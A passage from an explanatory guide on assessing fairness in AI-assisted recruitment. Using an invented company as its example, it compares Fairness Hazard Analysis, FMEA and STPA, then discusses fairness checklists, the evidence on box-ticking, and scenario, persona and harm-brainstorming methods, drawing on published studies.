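**Step C: assess each hazard.** The team describes what the hazard could lead to and which later decision it would affect first, since that may be the last chance to correct it. It then rates the impact and the likelihood. The impact is "none" if the difference in treatment is intentional and justified, in which case the team records it but adds no control. Otherwise it ranges from low, for minor unfairness to a few people, to critical, for structural unfairness that may break the law or the organisation's own policies. Likelihood ranges from rare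 to systemic, which means that the hazard is built into the process and will recur until someone changes it. An impact of "none" always means no risk. For the other levels, the team finds the likelihood in the first column of this matrix and reads across to the impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
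| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

**Step D attaches a control to each hazard.** A control changes the process to prevent unfair treatment, detect it or make up for it. It might add a second reviewer, change what the software displays or require a written reason. Linking each control to a hazard lets a later team see why the control exists before deciding whether to remove it.

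### A complete entry for the invented company

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | A recruiter reads an application with its score on the screen |
| Hazard | The recruiter follows the score without judging the application independently |
| Prompts that led to it | Cognitive bias, design bias |
| Consequence | Qualified women whom the model underrates do not get an interview |
| First decision affected | The invitation |
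| Further effects | The decision becomes a label when the company retrains the model |
| Impact | High |
| Likelihood | Likely |
| Risk from the matrix | High |
| Control | The software hides the score until the recruiter has rated the application against written criteria. The recruiter then gives a reason for the final decision, whether or not it agrees with the score |

The control requires people to make their own judgment before they see the model's recommendation, and to document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. If they had to give reasons only when they overrode the model, agreeing would be less work than disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists both requirements as measures against over-reliance, and also recommends auditing a sample of agreements and keeping workloads low enough for people to think.

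These measures take time. If an independent rating takes three minutes, rating 10,000 applications will take 500 hours, and the company wanted a model so that recruiters would not have to read every application closely. It could limit the control to, say, the 2,000 applications nearest the cut-off and a random tenth of the other 8,000, which would take 140 hours. Decisions on the remaining 7,200 would still depend on the score, so the entry should record that some risk remains and who accepted it.

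The risk rating is sensitive to the team's judgement of likelihood. If the team had called the hazard "possible" instead of "likely", the risk would be medium-high, and if it had chosen "systemic", the risk would be critical. Teams also need to be careful with the word "few" when they rate impact. A form that shuts out every applicant with a declared disability may affect few people, but it does them serious harm, and the impact rating should reflect that.

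### Trying the method on real recruitment

Broccia and colleagues first presented the method to two focus groups of six academics each, using a made-up recruitment process in which an AI ranked candidates. Three analysts had already found eight hazards in the process, including over-reliance on the ranking, so the academics commented on a finished analysis and did not have to produce one. They found the method clear and liked its attention to the whole process. They also pointed out that ratings of likelihood and impact are subjective, and that a team may not know how to look for a bias it has never heard of.

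The researchers then applied the method to recruitment at two organisations, an international manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and a university school with about 150. They interviewed staff for two hours at each, drew the process, and asked the staff to correct their account. Two researchers marked hazards on printed diagrams, working separately at first because each might notice things the other missed. Finally, they went through the hazards and proposed controls with the staff.

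| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Activities and decision points in the full diagram | 45 | 70 |
| Hazards | 15 | 14 |
| Share of process elements affected | About 27% | About 17% |
| Staff consulted | 1 | 2 |

The percentages are a poor measure for comparing how fair the organisations' processes are, because drawing the same process in more detail would lower its percentage. If the elements are the activities and decision points, both percentages correspond to 12 elements, and the manufacturer's is higher only because the school's diagram was larger.

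Only four of the 29 hazards related to AI, and all four concerned generated text, such as job advertisements and interview questions. The rest included job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate, interviews without a common structure, and senior members dominating a selection committee. Eight of the eleven types of hazard appeared in both organisations, which suggests that a team could usefully start from hazards found elsewhere. However, people reviewed the applications at both organisations, so only the made-up process tested how well the method deals with a model that scores applicants.

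Staff accepted most of the hazards, but one of their objections revealed an existing safeguard that the diagram had missed. The researchers had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruitment followed the rules. Staff rejected this as worded, because one of them oversaw the whole process for professorships and could withhold approval if something was wrong.

At the manufacturer, the researchers warned that the layout of a CV could affect how reviewers judged it, and proposed a standard application form. The director they consulted called the hazard "super realistic" but refused the form, which she thought too impersonal for a first contact with candidates. A team in this position should keep the hazard on its list and look for another control. For example, software could extract the same facts from every CV for the reviewer, and candidates could still write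 their CVs as they liked.

The school's staff also pointed to informal and exceptional personnel cases, part of what one of them called the "messy world around these processes". The diagram left these cases out, so analysing it could not reveal hazards in them. This is a serious limitation because informal arrangements are an obvious way to favour someone. A team can partly make up for it by identifying the last few people who joined outside the normal process and tracing how each one joined.

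The evaluation shows that the method can identify hazards that the people running a process recognise, but nobody put the proposed controls into practice and measured whether they made recruitment fairer. The only participants were three staff members responsible for the processes under review. No candidates took part, so when the manufacturer's director said that someone who is not extroverted is unqualified for a job whose description requires extroversion, no rejected candidate could question whether the job really needed it. The researchers who applied the method had also helped to develop it.

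The risk ratings remain largely untested. Broccia and colleagues did not calibrate them, so two teams might mean different things by "high". The ratings also did not affect which hazards received a control, because the researchers proposed one for every hazard. A company with less time would have to use the ratings to choose which hazards to work on. It would be safer to use them to decide what to discuss first than to drop every hazard below a certain level.

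### Two older methods from safety engineering

Fairness Hazard Analysis is new, and a company may already employ engineers who know other methods. Two of the best established are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Both come from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers have to anticipate accidents.

FMEA takes a system apart and asks how each function or step could fail. For each failure, the team gives a score from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). It multiplies them to get a risk priority number:

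RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the invented company's software misreads some CVs that have two columns. The team scores this failure 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 224. The form also fails with screen readers, and the team scores that failure 9, 2 and 8, giving 144. The second failure ranks lower only because few applicants use a screen reader, although it stops nearly all of those who do. If the team scored occurrence among the people affected, it might give 9 instead of 2, and the product would rise to 648. For fairness, a team should therefore score each failure separately for the groups it could affect.

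STPA starts from losses, meaning outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking the ethics of AI systems, gives "loss of fairness" as an example. The team then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, it asks how harm could result if the controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. Finally, it looks for reasons the controller might make these errors.

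At the invented company, a manager controls the model's cut-off. These are four ways in which that control could become unsafe:

- The manager leaves the cut-off unchanged after a new model has shifted all the scores.
- The manager raises it without asking for new true positive rates.
- The manager raises it halfway through a recruitment round, so later applicants face a higher standard.
- The manager raises it for a busy month and forgets to lower it again.

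A likely reason for all four is that the manager sees how many interviews take place but gets no feedback on which qualified people the company rejected. A list of individual failures might never have shown this, because the model, the form and the manager could all be working as intended.

### Choosing a method

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 practitioners from six technology companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Most of them assessed or researched the ethical risks of machine learning. They described their existing practice as inconsistent and liked the structure of both methods. But FMEA gave them little help in thinking about how people interact with a system. STPA helped more with this, though it was less familiar, and one ethicist warned that diagrams of control and feedback can oversimplify social relations. These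 were first impressions, as the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes and discussed it for about ten.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. They looked at the preparation of training data, the combination of models in a product, and an artist's use of it. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at these stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Each method produced 47 results in total, so neither was clearly more productive. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

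The two methods produced somewhat different findings. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words used by particular social groups, which could make the product work less well for artists from those groups. STPA also revealed problems between teams. For example, the people responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. The same researcher led both analyses, so one could have influenced the other. The researchers also had no list of actual failures to check the results against, and the counts alone don't show how many of the 47 items in each list mattered.

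One difficulty in applying STPA to AI, described in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), is that software can change from an adviser into a controller without any change to its code. The study examined a system under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of infection in premature babies. If a hospital requires doctors to use it, the system constrains decisions that officially belong to them. The same would happen at the invented company if a manager told recruiters to interview nobody who scored below 60. The study also recommends looking for harm from retraining, updates or wider use that outpaces the existing safeguards.

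None of these studies tried FMEA, STPA and Fairness Hazard Analysis on the same process. The choice therefore has to depend on what each one makes a team examine:

| Method | What the team examines | Most suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Hazard Analysis | Each step of a decision process, including human judgment | The team wants a first survey of the whole process |
| FMEA | Each function or step, and how it could fail | People who know one part well want to check it in detail |
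| STPA | Control and feedback between people, teams and software | Several teams or a supplier share control of the system |

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues advise starting STPA before FMEA, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change a single part. STPA also takes more preparation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a pilot by one or two people and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A recruitment department is unlikely to have such a person.

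The invented company would probably do best to start with Fairness Hazard Analysis, which its recruiters can follow without training in engineering. It could then use FMEA on the application form. If it bought its model from a supplier, an STPA diagram would help establish who can change the model, who hears about the change, and who has the authority to stop using the model.

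## Using a fairness checklist

A checklist helps to prevent a team from doing the work described so far once and never returning to it. It sets when the team must answer each question, who must answer it, and what happens if the answer is bad. At the invented company, for example, the project manager might have to confirm that someone has recalculated the true positive rates before a new cut-off takes effect, and postpone the change if nobody has.

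Without an agreed list, the questions a team asks about fairness depend on who is present. Balayn and Gadiraju, in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, found that developers followed no common standard in deciding which harms to worry about or what to do about them.

### A checklist designed with practitioners

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) set out to write a checklist that people would use. They noticed that few existing checklists were designed with practitioners, and that badly introduced checklists had failed in other fields. So they worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies, including product managers, data scientists and designers.

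The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people handled fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Most of the handling was informal. One interviewee's team had no process, and its engineers discussed a problem only if one of them happened to spot it. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some of their colleagues drafted a checklist from existing checklists and research.

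Two rounds of workshops followed. In the first, 19 people stuck notes on the draft to suggest changes and used coloured dots to mark the items that would be easy or hard to carry out. The researchers revised the list and showed it to 21 people in the second round, along with storyboards of a checklist succeeding or failing in an office. After a final revision, the list had 25 numbered items in six stages, which Madaio et al. published as *AI Fairness Checklist*:

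| Stage | What the team does | One suggested moment |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Describes the system's purpose and the people it affects, and considers whether it should exist | The meeting that approves the product |
| Define | Specifies the design, the datasets and the fairness criteria | A review of the specification |
| Prototype | Builds a first version, checks it against the criteria and tries it with users | The decision whether to go ahead |
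| Build | Repeats those checks on the version it will release | A review before release |
| Launch | Sets up ways to handle complaints and to withdraw the system | The final review before launch |
| Evolve | Watches for changes in use, in results and in what society expects | A regular product meeting |

Many of the checklist items follow the same pattern. The team defines something, such as a dataset, scrutinises it for harm to particular groups, and revises the definition to reduce that harm. If it can't, it has to document why, plan how to deal with the harm, and consider stopping development or, after launch, withdrawing the system. A manager or auditor can later challenge the written explanation.

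The list specifies timing and consequences, but rarely who is responsible. One exception is an item on sensitive uses, which has the team refer potential harms to the organisation's leadership. Anyone who adopts the list has to assign responsibility where the list doesn't specify it.

### Three items at the invented company

Suppose the invented company's team works through the whole list. Three of the items might lead to these requirements:

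| Checklist item | Invented finding | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Envision: consider whether to prohibit some uses | Employees' old application scores stay on file, where a manager deciding on redundancies could look them up | While a vacancy is open, only its recruiters can see the scores. Afterwards, only the people who calculate the yearly rates can see them, without names |
| Prototype: test with users from different groups, even if the system meets its fairness criteria | Four of 12 blind testers finish the application form, compared with 11 of 12 sighted testers. The form logs people out after 20 minutes and deletes their answers | An applicant must be able to stop at any point and resume within seven days without losing anything |
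| Launch: decide when to shut the system down | Nobody knows who could turn off the scores during a recruitment round | If the selection rates of women and men over a quarter differ by more than four percentage points, the head of recruitment must turn off the scores within two working days. Recruiters then use written criteria until someone has found the cause |

The first requirement concerns a decision unrelated to recruitment. A team that examined only its own process would probably have missed it, because the harm would come from another department using the scores for something else.

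A developer could not have found the problem with the form by analysing the model, or by checking only that a screen reader could read every field aloud. Madaio et al. give this kind of problem as the reason for testing a system with users after it has met its criteria, because the criteria may not cover every harm.

The shutdown rule uses selection rates because the company knows them immediately, whereas it has to wait for independent ratings to calculate true positive rates. About 750 women and 1,750 men apply in a quarter. If the company invites roughly 10% of each, chance alone will very rarely produce a four-point gap. The gap might still have a good explanation, so the rule leads to a pause and an investigation. The rule can't replace the yearly check of true positive rates.

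### Yes-or-no questions and prompts for discussion

Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues reviewed in 2020 consisted of yes-or-no questions. One was whether an organisation had a process for assessing risks, and an organisation could truthfully answer yes even if its process was useless.

Checklists of this kind work best when everyone knows the right answer in advance, as when a pilot confirms the position of a switch. Questions about fairness seldom have such an answer, so Madaio and colleagues wrote their items as prompts for discussion. For instance, a team has to define its own fairness criteria, and the list contains no thresholds. Some participants had worried that people would find ways to meet a threshold without making the system fairer.

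Prompts can be hard to act on. In a later study, a policy specialist liked an item about who will gain power from the system and who will lose it, but expected colleagues to ask what they could do about it. A team can also discuss a prompt thoughtfully and change nothing. The invented company would do better to use both prompts and yes-or-no questions. "Has anyone recalculated the rates since the cut-off last moved?" works as a yes-or-no question because it has a definite answer. "Who might stop applying because of the score?" needs a conversation, and the company should record what the team decides as a result.

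The order of the items matters as well. The European Commission's expert group on AI published an assessment list for trustworthy AI for organisations to assess themselves, and *E-LENS* includes a checklist inspired by it. Each ethical principle has one broad question that divides into narrower ones, and users can add more. Grouping the questions by principle makes it easy to see whether a principle is missing, but doesn't show when to ask about it. Participants in the Madaio workshops felt strongly that a list should follow their existing work, so the checklist from those workshops is organised by stage.

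### Adapting a general list to one product

A general checklist can cover many products but will miss details that matter for a particular product. Some organisations have written their own, as researchers at Spotify did for bias in music recommendations. Others start from a general list and adapt it, which takes more work than the usual advice to "customise" implies.

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they had adapted the 2020 checklist, or how they would. Three had already used it. The practitioners described adding the rules of their own field, such as US patient privacy law, and arguing about which items to remove. They also had to turn the remaining items into tasks, each with an owner and a deadline. Most expected a project or product manager to lead this, with help from data scientists.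 Far fewer mentioned experts from outside the team.

Fitting the checklist into existing procedures has its own risks. One practitioner wanted to add the fairness questions to the privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. That could save a meeting, but it could also reduce fairness to a minor part of privacy. Project management software usually treats a task as finished once somebody completes it, but teams have to reopen a fairness check whenever the data or the model changes.

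An adapted list can also be wrong for the next product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues describe a team that documented a dataset using a template, then modified its version for a second dataset that it believed to be similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset. If the invented company later builds a tool for choosing whom to promote, it should start again from the general list, not the one it edited for recruitment.

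The list also assumes a team builds a system from scratch. A company that buys a general-purpose model can't define the training data, so it has to decide which items to pass to the supplier. It should write those items into the contract, or each side may assume the other has dealt with them.

### What IEEE 7003 adds

A team that wants a fuller description of the work behind a checklist's prompts can consult the *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (IEEE 7003-2024), a 57-page document from the engineering association IEEE (2025). It centres on a "Bias Profile", which a team uses alongside the development process. The IEEE working group distinguishes harmful bias from the "productive" bias that guides a system's recommendations, much as ISO/IEC accept that some differences in treatment are fair.

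The standard focuses particularly on what happens when people use a system outside the conditions it was built for or misunderstand its results. IEEE describes guidelines for setting and communicating the boundaries within which developers have validated an algorithm. It also describes criteria for choosing validation data to check for bias, and suggestions for managing users' expectations so that, for example, they do not mistake a correlation for a cause.

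At the invented company, the guidance on boundaries might lead to a requirement that the software block scoring for any type of job on which the model hasn't been tested. This is stronger than a rule forbidding recruiters to use the model for such jobs, since a recruiter may not know the rule. The guidance on expectations might lead to a requirement that the screen accurately describe the score as an estimate of whether the company's past recruiters would have invited the applicant. If a woman with a career break gets a low score, a recruiter who reads "predicted suitability: 41" may conclude that career breaks make people worse at the job. The accurate description makes that mistake less likely.

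### How checklists fail

Box-ticking is the most familiar way a checklist fails. Several practitioners in the 2020 study feared that a checklist would make fairness seem like a matter of compliance, and one recalled people who had completed a security checklist and wrongly believed their software was secure. *AI Fairness Checklist* warns that completing it does not guarantee fairness. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that includes its own checklist, gives a similar warning.

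The clearest figures on box-ticking come from academic publishing. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers that researchers gave about their papers for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. The checklist has 23 questions, answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and authors sometimes have to explain a "no". In the main conference, about 45% of those explanations were blank or at most ten words long. In 6% of the checklists, answers to general questions contradicted answers to the detailed questions under them. More than half of the authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work.

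A short explanation can be adequate, and some papers probably carry little risk. The explanations also came from researchers describing finished papers, not from teams designing a product. Still, the contradictions are hard to explain except by carelessness.

Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which people could easily meet by padding. Asking for evidence is better, though someone has to read it. Authors who answered "yes" had to cite a section of their paper, and some who said they had discussed risks cited a section that covered only technical limitations. At the invented company, someone outside the project could pick three answers at each stage and open the files cited as evidence.

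Rewards can make box-ticking worse. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 conference submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but an author who noticed the pattern would still have a reason to answer "yes". A project manager whose bonus depends on a completed checklist has a similar incentive.

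People also skip items that seem redundant. Madaio and colleagues describe research that followed a series of airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought other checks covered them, and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended adapting the lists and having the co-pilot read out each item for the pilot to confirm.

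The fairness checklist similarly tempts teams to copy answers, because its "build" stage repeats much of its "prototype" stage. If the answers in both stages are identical, the team may have copied them without testing the new version. Teams may also skip items that are hard. Practitioners in the 2020 study expected particular trouble consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after launch. A checklist with every technical item complete but those two blank would suggest that the team did only the easy parts.

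A conscientious team may still have nobody with the authority to act on what it finds. One product manager in the 2024 study didn't know who could make the final decision to stop a project, or whether that person would need seniority or expertise in fairness. Another participant, who designed systems for clients, said that nobody clearly owned the checklist. A sign of this problem is that the team has recorded a serious concern but the launch date has not changed. This is easier to prevent than to correct, so before the first meeting the invented company should name one person who can stop the launch and another who takes over when that person is away.

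Finally, a checklist can lead the team to look only for the problems it lists and miss others, as can a taxonomy of sensitive characteristics. One warning sign is that every problem the team found matches an item on the list. As with a taxonomy, the team should write down its own concerns before reading the checklist. It can also end each meeting by asking what the list left out.

The evidence for crowding out is weaker than the evidence for the other failures. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues studied 30 practitioners and software toolkits that measure and reduce unfairness in a model's results (*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, 2023). More than half of the experienced practitioners had concerns about the toolkits, among them that they could narrow people's thinking. But the researchers saw no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider harms, such as whether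 a system should exist at all.

Twelve of the 30 participants did trust the toolkits too much, applying every available measure without considering what it meant, or declaring a model satisfactory once some figure reached a certain value. This was much more common among those new to fairness (six of ten) than among the most experienced (two of 11). If checklists have the same effect, people new to fairness, who most need a checklist, are also the most likely to misuse it.

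### Whether checklists help people find more problems

No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people who use a fairness checklist find more problems than people who don't. Madaio and colleagues planned to pilot their checklist, but their 2020 paper reports how practitioners helped design it and what those practitioners expected from it. The 2024 study is about the work of adapting the checklist.

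Other tools for responsible AI have a similar gap. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, mostly software toolkits, documentation templates and workshop guides. (Madaio also led both checklist studies.) The evaluations mainly measured usability. Only four of the publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool caused the intended change in how people develop AI. Two of those four described their results as "initial"; one set came from a classroom and the other from a series of pilot workshops.

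Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from a list of 145, so the sample is not representative. Their distinction is still important because many of these tools are meant to interrupt people's usual way of working, and a tool may be easy to use because it changes so little. In many evaluations, researchers also watched one person working alone. This can show whether someone understands a checklist, but not whether a manager will accept a delay because of it.

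The study of toolkits by Balayn and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. Ten practitioners with no practical experience of fairness methods first planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. They then had a tutorial on a toolkit and worked on a similar problem, predicting how much people would use medical services. Before the tutorial, they did not think about the fairness of the model's results on their own. Afterwards, they discussed it and began to consider ways to make the results fairer.

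However, no group did the second task without the tutorial, and the interviewers' questions may have caused some of the change. One participant said that the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. Participants could also be expected to talk about fairness just after a lesson on it, and the study did not observe them back at work.

A proper test would give many teams the same flawed design and randomly assign them to work with or without a checklist. The teams without one should still hold a fairness meeting of the same length, or the experiment might only show that spending time on the subject helps. The researchers should count problems on the list separately from those that aren't, to see whether the checklist makes teams miss problems it leaves out. They would then have to follow some real projects to see whether the teams changed anything.

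### The case for using one anyway

Madaio and colleagues defend checklists mainly as a way to start discussions that would not otherwise happen, and to support the people who start them. In the companies they studied, fairness work often depended on a few committed individuals, who risked a reputation for causing delays. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel", because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to raise a concern. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without being labelled a troublemaker. If a checklist requires somebody to present objections at the launch meeting, whoever does so is only following the procedure.

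Evidence from operating theatres supports this. Surgeons at first refused to use safety checklists, but studies that Madaio and colleagues cite found that after hospitals introduced them, nurses felt more able to raise concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. Software teams differ from surgical ones, since a surgeon usually learns quickly when something has gone wrong, whereas a company may never learn that it rejected good applicants. Structural engineers, who may be a closer comparison, use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

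Practitioners also pointed out that official procedures get time and money, while busy teams drop good intentions first. One had seen teams release products despite known accessibility problems, but delay releases once formal checks were established. Adapting a list may also have benefits of its own. Several participants in the 2024 study thought that going through the items together would make their colleagues more aware of possible harms and give them a common vocabulary.

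This defence is plausible, but it rests mostly on what people hoped a checklist would do. It also depends on how an organisation uses the list. A project manager who fills it in alone starts no discussion and supports nobody. One experienced participant said the list was useful for people who engaged in good faith, but didn't know how to make an organisation do so. The invented company should therefore complete its checklist in a meeting that includes a recruiter, a developer and the person who can stop the launch, and the minutes should record each objection and reply.

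## Evaluating the design with scenarios

A scenario about a particular applicant makes it harder to overlook how a system could disadvantage carers. Suppose a woman left a payroll job in 2021 to look after her father and went back to work in 2024. The invented company's form asks why she left, but caring isn't among the listed reasons, so she picks "other". The software counts two years of continuous service. The model learned from recruiters who disliked gaps, so it gives her a low score, and she ends up near the bottom of a list that a busy recruiter reads from the top. If the developers were asked only "Could the system disadvantage carers?", they might say no, thinking that the model can't take caring into account because the form doesn't ask about it.

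A scenario is a concrete situation that a team describes to ask how a system would treat a particular person or group. Before the system is built, the team can follow a person, such as an applicant, through the design, and at each step somebody has to say what would happen to her. If nobody knows, the design has a gap at that step.

### The six parts of a scenario

A story can be vivid and still leave developers unsure what to build. Software architects have a standard form for making one testable, the quality attribute scenario, which they use for properties such as speed and security. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) applies it to machine-learning models. The form has six parts, which the payroll worker's case could fill like this:

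| Part | What it specifies | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what starts the event | An applicant who spent three years caring for her father |
| Stimulus | What reaches the system | An application with a gap in employment from 2021 to 2024 |
| Part affected | What has to respond | The form, the model and the recruiter's screen |
| Conditions | The circumstances at the time | The busiest week of the year, when recruiters read applications in order of score |
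| Response | What should happen | The applicant's place in the list depends on her skills and experience, and the gap does not lower it |
| Measure | How to check the response | Testers submit copies of applications with and without a gap and compare how many of each the company invites |

The conditions are easy to leave out, but a test that ignored the workload would not show how much the harm from a low score can vary. Recruiters might read every application in a quiet week, so a low score would do the payroll worker little harm, but in a busy week the same score could keep her from getting an interview.

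Changing one entry produces a new scenario. The gap could belong to a man who was ill, a refugee who was not allowed to work, or someone who was in prison. The team may agree at once about the first two and argue about the third, because a conviction matters for a few jobs. It is better to have that argument now than to let a developer settle it alone. However, the form doesn't help a team decide whom to put in the top row.

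### Walking through the design as one person

A persona is a fictional character, based on research about real people, who represents one type of user. Teams usually give the character a name, a picture, goals and frustrations, then ask what the character would do at each step. For fairness, the personas have to include people whom the system judges as well as people who operate it. The invented company could walk through its design as the payroll worker and then as a recruiter with 300 applications to read by Friday.

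In *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability*, Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) tested whether personas change what developers are willing to build. They gave 79 computer science undergraduates 27 user stories for a facial recognition system in a shopping mall. Nine of the features would benefit social justice, nine would harm it and nine were neutral. The researchers randomly assigned the students to receive personas, a stakeholder map (a diagram of the people a project affects), both or neither. The students then scored each story from 1 (don't implement) to 4 (high priority). Magalhães and colleagues later adapted this task for their experiment on pairs of students.

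| Students received | Number of students | Average score, harmful stories | Average score, beneficial stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 2.46 | 3.28 |
| Stakeholder map | 19 | 2.30 | 3.39 |
| Personas | 16 | 1.98 | 3.34 |
| Both | 24 | 2.15 | 3.28 |

Students who received only personas gave harmful stories lower scores than students who received neither, with an odds ratio of 0.42. If a student who received neither had a 50% chance of giving a harmful story at least medium priority, personas alone would reduce that chance to about 30%. No other difference from the students who received neither was statistically significant.

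A score of 2 meant "low priority", so on average the personas moved harmful features down the list without removing them, and a company with spare time might still build them. Students who received both tools had the same personas, yet their scores fell less, and chance could explain the fall (p = 0.076). Perhaps the map distracted them, or perhaps the result for the 16 students with personas alone was partly luck. The two groups with personas averaged 2.08 combined, against 2.38 for the two without, so a modest effect is still plausible. Ayoola and colleagues had calculated that they needed 104 students to detect a medium-sized effect.

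The stories were also clearer than most real requests. Before the experiment, the researchers revised or replaced stories until all six people agreed on how to classify every one. A recruiter's request to see "years of continuous service" would probably have been revised or replaced, because it sounds harmless. Like the experiment on pairs, this one can't show whether a persona helps a team notice a missing requirement.

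Developers also have to find the personas credible. *Putting a Face to the Issue* (2026) reports that open-source developers checked personas, which an AI tool had generated from users' problem reports, against what they already knew about their users. They tended to reject any that conflicted with it. This is a reasonable defence against badly made personas, since misrepresenting users could be "devastating for the project", as one developer warned. But a persona that only confirms what developers believe is of little use. If someone at the invented company objects that "our applicants aren't like that", the persona may be wrong, or applicants like that may have given up on the form. The company should therefore link each important detail of a persona to an interview or record that developers can check.

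### Imagining harms

Another way to write a scenario is to start from an error and ask whom it would hurt. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) presents a framework for doing this systematically. A language model reads a description of the planned system and lists the people it could affect. These people form the rows of a table, and the ways the system could go wrong form the columns. Each cell becomes a short unfinished story in which the reader is, for example, an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified. The story ends with "you may be harmed because...", and people or a language model complete the sentence.

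For the invented company, a few completed cells might look like this:

| Person | The system rejects a good applicant | The system recommends an unsuitable applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | She loses the interview and stops applying for jobs at her old level | She gets a job she can't do and soon has another gap to explain |
| Other applicants | Friends with similar histories hear about it and don't apply | Someone suitable loses the place |
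| The recruiter | He never learns of the mistake | His manager blames him for trusting the score |

Buçinca and colleagues tried the framework on five systems, including one for hiring. Ninety-eight online workers and GPT-3, an early language model, produced 4,113 completions, and the researchers classed only 7% of them as meaningless. In the hiring case, the workers came up with an average of 11.1 distinct types of harm for each kind of person affected, GPT-3 with 10.9, and the two together with 13.6. The researchers conclude that combining people with a model gives more varied harms than either alone. That may be true, but each story had three completions from workers and three from GPT-3, so the combined set was twice as large as either source's. Doubling the completions from either source alone would probably have added some new types too.

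The researchers expected stories about a repeated error to elicit different harms from stories about a single error, but they found no significant difference. They suspect the change in wording was too subtle, since in one case it was only from "a post" to "posts". Bias is a repeated error that falls on the same people, so a team using this method should make the repetition explicit in its stories, for example by writing "the system keeps rejecting people who have had a career break".

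Nine professionals in responsible AI brainstormed harms on their own and then looked at those generated by the tool. All found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One remarked that "other applicants" are easily forgotten. Several worried that a tool like this replaces thinking up harms with reading through hundreds of them.

### What harm-generating tools improve

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested in *Farsight* whether such a tool changes how people think once they stop using it. Farsight works inside the software where people write instructions for a language model and shows them possible uses, affected people, harms and news reports of related incidents. Forty-two people who build AI prototypes first had ten minutes to list the harms of an email summariser unaided. Each then used Farsight, a simpler version or a written guide on a different task. Finally, they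 listed the harms of an article summariser, again unaided.

After using Farsight, people listed 2.4 more harms than before, and after using the simpler version they listed 3.0 more. Those who had the written guide listed slightly fewer. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, and neither rating changed significantly. However, the raters barely agreed. Their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ratings this noisy could have hidden a real improvement or decline, so it is unclear whether the extra harms were worth listing.

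The change in how people approached the task is more encouraging. At first, most started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use the product and who else it would affect. During the tool session, Farsight suggested that a personnel department might screen job applicants with a program that detects toxic language. One participant then realised that the program might misjudge people from under-represented groups and so undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

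In both studies, people used the tools alone. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without an AI assistant in ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas about a companion chatbot, but many of the additional ideas were benefits. Assisted teams listed 96 risks and unassisted teams listed 80, and raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible and more severe. For a system that allocates donated kidneys, the totals were 46 and 42 risks, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity.

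These totals come from very few teams. Six of the workshops were about the chatbot, three with the assistant and three without, so one talkative group could account for much of the difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and might not have recognised a good insight about transplants. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a language model is trained on much more text about chatbots than about how a particular hospital or recruitment department works.

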